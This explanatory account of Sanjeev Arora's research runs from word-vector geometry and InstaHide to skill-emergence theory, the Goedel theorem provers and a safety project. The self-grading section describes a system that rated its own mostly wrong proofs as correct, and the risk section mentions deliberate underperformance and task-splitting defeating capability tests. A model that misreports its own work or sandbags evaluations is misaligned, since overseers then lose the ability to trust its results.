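The explanation begins with an observation by GloVe's designers that "food" appears about equally often near "king" and "queen", while "he" appears more often near "king" and "dress" more often near "queen". The ratio of a word's frequency near "king" to its frequency near "queen" is similar to the corresponding ratio for "man" and "woman". In the model, the logarithm of each ratio is the inner product of the context word's vector with the difference v_king − v_queen, divided by the vectors' dimension d, plus some error. Each of the 68,430 context words therefore supplies one equation for the same 300 unknowns, the entries of that difference. Because the ratios for "man" and "woman" are similar, their equations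 have nearly the same solution. With more than 200 equations for every unknown, the errors largely cancel. Arora and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks by a factor of order √(n/d) for n words, which is about 15 here.

This also explains an old finding that short vectors solve analogies better than very long ones. The training never involves analogies, so there is no reason to apply the usual explanation, which was that smaller models generalize better.

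The argument derives the geometry from the regular ratios but doesn't explain why language has such ratios. The model also ignores grammar, which weakened its results on grammatical analogies. Vectors trained with its formula solved only 61 per cent of these, against 71 per cent for one version of word2vec. They solved 84 per cent of analogies about meaning, against 85 per cent for GloVe.

### One vector, several meanings

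"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, yet an embedding gives it a single vector. Many researchers assumed that this lost the separate senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that the vector is close to a weighted sum:

v_tie ≈ α₁ v_clothing sense + α₂ v_match sense + …

Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. In a slightly modified version of the 2015 model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. If 60 per cent of the uses of "tie" concern clothing and 40 per cent sport, the average for the word is 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the sport average.

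To test this, the team paired unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word, and trained vectors for the invented words. With ten pairs, the cosine between the predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The cosine stayed above 0.7 even when invented words replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

Recovering a word's senses from its vector is harder, because a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The team used sparse coding, which looks for a limited set of directions such that each word's vector is approximately a combination of a few of them. They settled on about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and at most five per word. For "tie", the method found atoms for clothing, league seasons, goalless matches and electrical wiring, plus a mistaken one for opera singers.

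In another test, the program had to pick out an ambiguous word's true senses from 20 candidates, most of which belonged to other words. When it picked four, it found 75 per cent of the true senses, and 65 per cent of its picks were right. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. The atoms alone were too coarse for this task, since English has far more than 2,000 word senses, so the program also used the word's own vector.

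Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, later took up the idea. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites the word-sense paper in its study of how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Since 2023, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders, small networks that do much the same job as sparse coding, to split a language model's internal states into interpretable features. Unlike the vector for "tie", which adds up senses that rarely occur together, a model's internal state combines features that are all relevant to the text it is processing.

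### InstaHide

A privacy method from the same period was less successful. In *Solving the Mysteries of Deep Learning*, an April 2020 Institute for Advanced Study interview, Arora said that a company might be able to train a model on people's data without holding the data. "I realize this sounds impossible, but yes," he said, but he added that the technique was new and worked only in some settings. He contrasted it with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals but, he said, leaves their data on the company's servers.

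Later in 2020 Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Arora published InstaHide, a method of this kind for images. Before an image leaves its owner, InstaHide blends it with several others in random proportions and flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The result looks like noise, but a network can learn from many of these blends with only a modest loss of accuracy. Some of the added images can come from a huge public collection. The designers argued that anyone trying to undo a blend would have to find which images from that collection were used, a task that resembles known hard problems. InstaHide took second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, which Princeton Engineering's *Sanjeev Arora* page lists as an award for a method "to meld privacy and deep learning".

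Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke the scheme the same year without solving the hard problem it relied on. They removed the random signs by taking absolute values, then trained a network to recognize which disguised images shared an original. They combined the different versions of each original so that the other images in the blends averaged out. The designers had issued a public challenge of 5,000 disguised versions of 100 private images, and the attack recovered recognizable copies of the originals. The difficulty of undoing a single blend did not protect the images, because training requires many blends of the same picture.

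In 2021 Arora and his coauthors returned to the question, this time for federated learning, where the images stay on their owners' devices and an attacker sees only the updates computed from them. InstaHide combined with other defences withstood the best attacks then known, with a small loss of accuracy. But InstaHide did not make disguised images safe to publish, which was the more ambitious goal that the 2020 challenge had tested.

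### A theory of skills

By 2023, work on why training succeeds had turned to large language models. In their basic training, these models learn to predict the next word, yet larger models could do tasks that smaller ones could not, which researchers call emergence. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Anirudh Goyal tried to explain why the ability to combine skills grows along with the skills themselves. Arora did the work while at Google DeepMind, where Goyal was a researcher.

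They sidestep the mathematics of training and start from a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to experiments. For a model with N adjustable parameters, trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), the average prediction error is

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language, because most sentences can continue in several ways and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. Only the other two terms, the excess error, come from the model's shortcomings. Raising D from 100 billion to a trillion lowers the last term from 0.34 to 0.18, a small change in the total but nearly half of that term.

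Excess error matters because it includes misunderstandings. Arora and Goyal use a classic example from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows at once who feared violence. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has an error of log 2 on that question, and all of that error is excess. A model with low excess error cannot make many mistakes like this.

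The theory represents language as a random graph with skills on one side and short passages of text on the other. A link means that understanding the passage requires the skill. Each passage has links to k skills chosen independently at random. At test time, the model answers multiple-choice questions that test its understanding of each passage, and its competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require that skill. The theory assumes that errors on these questions closely track the excess error. It doesn't require a list of the skills, but it assumes that there are far fewer skills than passages.

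Suppose the model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages. Its failure rate on the passages for a particular skill could be higher or lower, because the mistakes might cluster, for example on passages that require irony. Nobody knows where the mistakes fall, so Arora and Goyal allow for the worst possible set and use the randomness of the links to limit its effect.

Let θ be the share of passages with mistakes. Their theorem says that at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have at most a fraction βθ of their passages among the mistakes, provided that

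H(θ) < kθ · KL(αβ, α).

H(θ) measures how many different sets of that size exist. KL(αβ, α) measures how unlikely it is that a fraction α of the skills would receive a fraction αβ of the links by chance. When each passage needs enough skills, this improbability outweighs the number of possible sets, so no set of mistakes can fall disproportionately on too many skills. With θ at 10 per cent and eight skills per passage, the condition guarantees a success rate of at least 69 per cent on four-fifths of the skills. With 16 skills per passage the guarantee rises to about 75 per cent, so on this account complex text is better training material than simple text.

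The argument extends to combinations of skills if the passages are joined at random into pairs. Each pair of passages needs 2k random skills, or equivalently k random pairs of skills, and is at most twice as likely to contain a mistake as a single passage. If scaling up the model has halved the errors, the calculation for pairs of skills is the same as the earlier one for single skills. Under the scaling law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess error. So a tenfold increase gives the model the same guarantee on pairs of skills that it had on single skills, and another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four.

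The model cannot have practised all these combinations. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five. Ten trillion words of training text, cut into passages of 100 words, make 100 billion passages. If each passage needed exactly five skills, they would cover at most 1.2 per cent of the sets. But a passage that needs ten skills contains 252 sets of five, so the same text could in principle cover them all. Arora and Goyal's own example leaves a wider margin, since 10,000 skills in sets of eight make more than 10^27 combinations, far more than any training set could cover.

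### The Skill-Mix test

Arora, Goyal and several colleagues tested the idea later in 2023 with Skill-Mix. In this test, a model gets a topic and k skills picked at random from a list of about 100, and must write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 70B graded the answers, and people spot-checked the grades. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, while most other models of the time struggled with fewer. By the counting argument above, most of those combinations were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-4's training data. The result became Arora's main evidence in the debate over whether models merely parrot their training data.

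Skill-Mix tests writing, whereas the theory covers only reading comprehension, so a good score supports the general idea without confirming the theorem. The answers are also hard to grade. In an early trial that Arora and Goyal reproduce, a chatbot had to illustrate four skills, including logical reasoning and a simple understanding of physics. It described a man watching a sunset and counted his resulting calm as the logic and the setting sun as the physics, though a strict grader might have accepted neither.

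### Objections and follow-ups

Arora and Goyal acknowledge some of the limits themselves. Their guarantee covers only text like the training data, and a model that meets it may still not learn some skills and many combinations of skills. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of some skills, such as understanding irony, because one of the answers tends to give away the joke. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on the questions track the excess error, and the one theorem they offer in support uses artificial questions about which group of words the next word belongs to.

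Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, object that the theory assumes the scaling law and cannot explain why performance sometimes stalls as models grow. They distinguish concepts, which a model learns from text, from skills, which it builds out of concepts. In their version, a model learns a concept from a passage in which every other concept is already familiar. From this they derive the rule that model size and training data should grow in proportion. Their version also predicts that performance jumps suddenly when enough pairs of skills have appeared together to link most skills into one network, and plateaus when a task mixes skills of different levels. They rely on another strong assumption, that a model able to combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C.

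In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo criticised the idea of emergence itself, arguing that sudden new abilities are a mirage produced by the way researchers score models. If a task has five steps and earns credit only when all are right, a steady rise in accuracy per step from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent lifts the score from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. Nayak and Varshney accept the argument but maintain that an underlying ability, such as combining several skills, can still appear abruptly. The argument challenges Arora and Goyal less, because their theory predicts gradual improvement, which they call "slow emergence".

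The assumption that skills occur independently looks weaker in light of later experiments. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on two unrelated tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times or so, because progress on it sped up once the network had learned the common one. Skills can thus compete for the same training even when they are unrelated, which a theory based only on the final error cannot capture.

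In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the performance of nine language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composites during training. One composite was turning a verb into its "-ing" form and capitalizing it. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in much the same order (average rank correlation 0.81), and composites mostly came after their parts. Arora and Goyal's theory also predicts that combinations lag behind single skills. But no skill depends on another in the theory's random graph, so it doesn't explain why these models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late.

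## Directing Princeton Language and Intelligence, and his public views on AI

Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) opened on 26 September 2023, a few months after Arora and Goyal proposed their theory of skills. According to The Daily Princetonian, PLI took about a year to set up, and the sudden popularity of ChatGPT sped up the process. It aimed to understand how large AI models work, to help people in other disciplines use them in research and teaching, and to study their social and ethical effects and find ways to prevent harm.

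At the launch, Arora announced that PLI would soon have a computing budget of $10 million. By March 2024 the university had 300 Nvidia H100 chips for AI research, according to Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024). Arora told the student newspaper that sorting a large body of text through ChatGPT would probably cost a researcher more than using the university's own hardware, and that a local model might be legally safer for proprietary data. The provost, Jennifer Rexford, argued that universities should do research that companies have little incentive to fund, such as work in the humanities and on how to evaluate and govern language models. She saw Princeton's own money as a way to get PLI started, and said it "would be a failure" if PLI needed that money indefinitely.

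PLI later became one of three initiatives in the Princeton AI Lab. Liu explains in *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence* that the university meant each initiative to be the academic equivalent of a start-up, which might grow, merge, support itself or give way to something new. Since September 2026 PLI has belonged to a new academic unit, Data and Intelligent Systems, that grew partly out of the lab. Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026) also announced a separate AI Alignment and Safety initiative under Elad Hazan, who directs Google DeepMind's Princeton lab and was Arora's doctoral student. PLI's stated subjects overlap with the new initiative's, since its university profile still lists safety, policy and ethics. Arora was still PLI's director in March 2026, according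 to *2026 Ding Shum Lecture* (2026), Harvard CMSA's notice for a talk he gave there.

### Goedel-Prover

Much of Arora's recent research concerns AI that proves theorems. He has worked with Chi Jin, Danqi Chen and others at PLI on Goedel-Prover, a series of openly available models that write formal proofs in Lean. A person or another program states the theorem in Lean. The model then writes a proof, which may use results from Lean's library, and the Lean compiler checks it. The compiler reads the whole proof, unlike the spot checker of the PCP theorem. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and the compiler can identify the correct proofs without a human grader.

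Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. For *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), people inspected a sample of the unsolved problems from an earlier training set and found that over 80 per cent were bad translations. The team trained a better translator, which acceptably translated 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for a rival.

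In each round of training, the prover attempts a large set of problems, Lean discards the wrong proofs, and the model trains on the rest. The model learns nothing from problems that are far too hard, because it never produces a correct proof to train on. So when it fails, the system creates an easier problem, either by extracting an unfinished step from the failed proof or by prompting a general language model for a simpler variant. When the model succeeds, the system gives it a harder variant. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct proofs, uses only problems that the model solves sometimes but at most 75% of the time.

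When a proof fails, Lean's compiler also reports where it went wrong, and the model gets two chances to repair it. Long training improved the model's first try but made its attempts too similar, so 32 tries together solved fewer problems than before. Averaging the trained model's parameters with its starting parameters restored some of the variety.

Goedel-Prover-V2's training began with proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 671 billion parameters. The smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 billion parameters, solved 84.6 per cent of the problems in MiniF2F, a set from high-school competitions, against 82.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. So a model can outperform the one that supplied its training proofs when a reliable check filters out the incorrect ones. Others have since built on Goedel-Prover-V2; *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), for example, uses it inside a system that breaks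 a theorem into parts when a direct proof fails.

### Goedel-Architect

For *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Arora's group built a system around an existing open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead of training a new one. The system first writes a blueprint, a network of definitions and intermediate claims (lemmas) that leads up to the theorem. Each lemma has a precise Lean statement and a list of the other lemmas its proof may use. Copies of the model then try to prove all the lemmas at once. If some proofs fail, the system keeps the finished ones, revises the blueprint and tries again.

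The system uses these failures to revise the blueprint. One problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, requires a proof that if n^c is a whole number for every positive whole number n, then c is a non-negative whole number. The blueprint included the claim that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function, such as n² or n³. The prover disproved it with the function that is always zero. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which excludes that function. The system disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems.

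| System | Date | MiniF2F (244 problems) | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | February 2025 | 57.6% (32 attempts) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | August 2025 | 90.4% (32 attempts, with repairs) | 86 of 644 (184 attempts) |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | 99.2% (one run) | 508 of 672 (one run) |
| Goedel-Architect with plain-language proofs | June 2026 | 100% (extra runs on two problems) | 597 of 672 (four runs) |

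Part of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, but a controlled comparison isolates the effect of the method. On 200 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 6.5 per cent when it had to write each proof in one go, even with 32 attempts. It solved 54.5 per cent when it could consult Lean and search the library as it worked, and 76 per cent with blueprints. Feedback from Lean accounts for most of the gain. The single run over all of PutnamBench cost $294. Chung and colleagues estimate that Hilbert, the next-best open system, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would cost about $163,000.

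The team studied nine of the hardest problems, which Goedel-Architect had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. It solved all nine once it could base its blueprint on a proof in ordinary language from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On these problems, its contribution was to turn Gemini's proof into a complete formal one. It also solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and needed Gemini's proofs for those three too. That score is the best guide to its ability on new problems, because the contest took place after the training data for all the models ended.

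### When a model grades itself

No compiler can check a proof written in ordinary language, so researchers often have one copy of a model write the proof and another grade it. They hope that checking a proof is easier than finding one, which is also the intuition behind the conjecture that P and NP differ. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Arora's group examined why this approach goes wrong. An earlier system of this kind graded its own solutions to 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems as fully correct, but most of those solutions were completely wrong.

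They attribute this to the writer revising until the grader has no more objections. This removes the visible faults but can leave a fatal one that the grader mistakes for a minor slip. They call this trap a cognitive well. To avoid it, they take the doubtful step out of the proof and state it as a separate claim. Fresh copies of the model, which haven't seen the surrounding argument, then try to prove both the claim and its opposite. If a copy proves the opposite, the writer looks for another idea.

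With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method scored 87.6 per cent on the same 30 problems at about $9 each, according to an automatic grader that used reference solutions. The method raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.8 per cent in a single call to 85.7 per cent. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which the company had not released, scored even higher at an undisclosed cost. Thirty problems are a small sample, but the method also outscored its rivals on two larger sets.

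### Open research and the leading laboratories

In a notice on a job site, PLI says it is committed to keeping AI know-how "in the public sphere". Arora's mathematics projects follow that policy. His group released the models, code and data for Goedel-Prover-V2 and the prompts for the plain-language system. In its papers, the group stresses that a university can afford the costs. Goedel-Architect was the strongest fully open system in its June 2026 comparison, although some closed systems already solved more than 99 per cent of PutnamBench.

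The gap is wider in research mathematics. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. In July, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reported that Fable worked alone. In October, an unreleased OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Goedel-Architect's published results are all on competition problems, whose answers people already know. Arora's group has shown how to get far more out of a cheap model, but companies with much larger budgets made these discoveries, and his systems depend on models that companies trained.

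### A superhuman AI mathematician

Arora had predicted success of this kind in September 2025 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinners in mathematics and computing meet young researchers. He defined a superhuman AI mathematician as a model that can, over time, prove all the theorems humans have proved and others besides. Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, quotes him as saying that "Superhuman AI is really likely to happen." He expected it to arrive first in mathematics because a computer can verify the answers.

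In the abstract of the talk, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora names two beliefs that make people sceptical of the idea. One is that theorems about the limits of computation stand in the way. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide every mathematical question, and if P differs from NP, even some fairly short proofs may take impossibly long to find. Arora answers that these results rule out a machine that proves everything, but a superhuman mathematician only has to do better than people, who have proved a small part of what is provable.

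Arora also disputes the other belief, that AI cannot go beyond the human work it learned from. He describes a loop much like the one that trains Goedel-Prover, in which the AI also writes the questions, Lean checks its answers, and people are not involved at all. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports that Arora gave another advantage of AI, that it is "basically tireless". Arora was more guarded in the notice for his Harvard talk, which calls self-improvement a hypothesis and says that the Princeton systems provide evidence for it but also reveal "important hurdles and open questions".

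The results of 2026 support his view that mathematics would come early. They don't quite meet his definition, which requires a model to prove everything humans have proved and more, because successes on selected open problems cannot establish that.

At a panel in Heidelberg, Arora also guessed that AI would be good at making conjectures, which he called "the creative part" of mathematics. Another panellist, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He, was doubtful. He said no AI had yet met his standard, which was a conjecture reached without human steering that people could understand and would find interesting enough to work on. The main results of 2026 settled conjectures that people had made, so they don't resolve this disagreement.

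Maia Fraser, a mathematician at the University of Ottawa, objected that people will leave the loop only if they choose to. Arora seemed untroubled by the prospect. In *Mathematicians' New Best Friend?*, Skuse reports that he compared mathematics to chess, which is more popular than ever although machines have long been better at it. He expected people to enjoy mathematics more once every child could have an excellent AI teacher. The comparison doesn't address whether anyone would still pay young researchers to do mathematics, which worried many of those there.

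### Parrots and metacognition

Arora has argued in several talks against treating language models as mimics. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. *Parrots No More* (Balsinde, 2025) summarizes Arora's reply, which he gave in a lecture on 22 May 2025 for the online economics series Markus' Academy. Arora cited the Skill-Mix results and pointed out that a model has too few parameters to memorize its training text, about a trillion for some 20 trillion words. He also cited training loops like Goedel-Prover's, in which a model trains on its own correct answers. This improves performance even on topics outside the training questions, whereas a model that could only repeat what it had read should learn nothing from it.

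These arguments are strong against the idea that models copy. They bear less directly on the other part of the parrot charge, that models don't understand what their words mean, because a system could in principle produce new and correct text without understanding it. Arora also mentioned that researchers had found that reasoning models trained with these loops made up facts more often, and that it was unclear whether this problem was inherent.

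Part of the lecture dealt with LLM metacognition, a language model's ability to name and sort the skills that a task requires. Arora had studied it with Aniket Didolkar and others in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024). They asked a model to name the skill needed for each problem in a mathematics set, group similar names into broader skills, and relabel the problems. In one case the model reduced about 500 names to 22, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024). For each new problem, a model picked the relevant skill from the list and saw solved examples of it before answering. It solved more problems this way than with standard step-by-step prompting.

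The labels can also be used to produce training data. In another 2024 project that Arora described, GPT-4o listed skills useful for following instructions, then wrote 4,000 questions and answers, each combining two randomly chosen skills. A version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on this set, which was far smaller than usual, performed about as well as leading models. Arora concluded that AI-written text can be better than human text for some kinds of training.

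Calling this "metacognition" goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that a model's skill labels are useful, but the model could have learned those categories from textbooks, which also sort problems by skill, without any insight into its own workings. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters's view that important differences from human metacognition remain, including how far training can improve it.

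### An upper bound on risk

Arora now wants to apply these ideas to safety. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, is funding him to build on skill emergence and LLM metacognition and develop a way to measure an upper bound on the risk from a model. The organization presents this method as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

Red-teaming gives only a lower bound on the harm a model can do, because testers who find no harmful answer may have missed the right prompt. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer. The true rate for such requests is then probably below 0.3 per cent, though attackers don't choose theirs at random. At a billion requests a day, that still allows up to three million harmful answers.

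Any claim about untested requests needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by other researchers, assumes that the risk from the worst request grows with the number of requests according to a power law, and uses this to extrapolate from small tests to large-scale use. The forecast fails if the risk stops following that power law at larger scale.

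The public description of Arora's project doesn't explain its method, but Skill-Mix suggests one possible method. A model could list the skills that a dangerous task requires, and testers could measure how many of them it can combine. If the task takes eight and the model always fails beyond five, the task should be out of its reach. That conclusion would hold only if the list were complete and the failures reflected a lack of ability, not a refusal, a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance. Even then, the model could get around the limit if it had memorized the whole procedure from its training data, or if a user split the task into two parts with four skills each. Further training or better tools could also raise the limit after the test.

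One project on the funder's list, *Tests of Compositional Generalization as an “Upper Bound” on AI Safety Risks*, fits this description. The quotation marks around “Upper Bound” suggest something looser than a guarantee. No results from the project appear to be public yet.

Arora has said little in public about AI risk more generally. His Princeton page lists his research interest as mathematical and conceptual understanding that will enable "better and safer AI". In the May 2025 lecture he noted that researchers were beginning to discuss how to teach a system far more capable than people to behave, but he did not offer an answer. He has no known public position on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or how governments should regulate AI.
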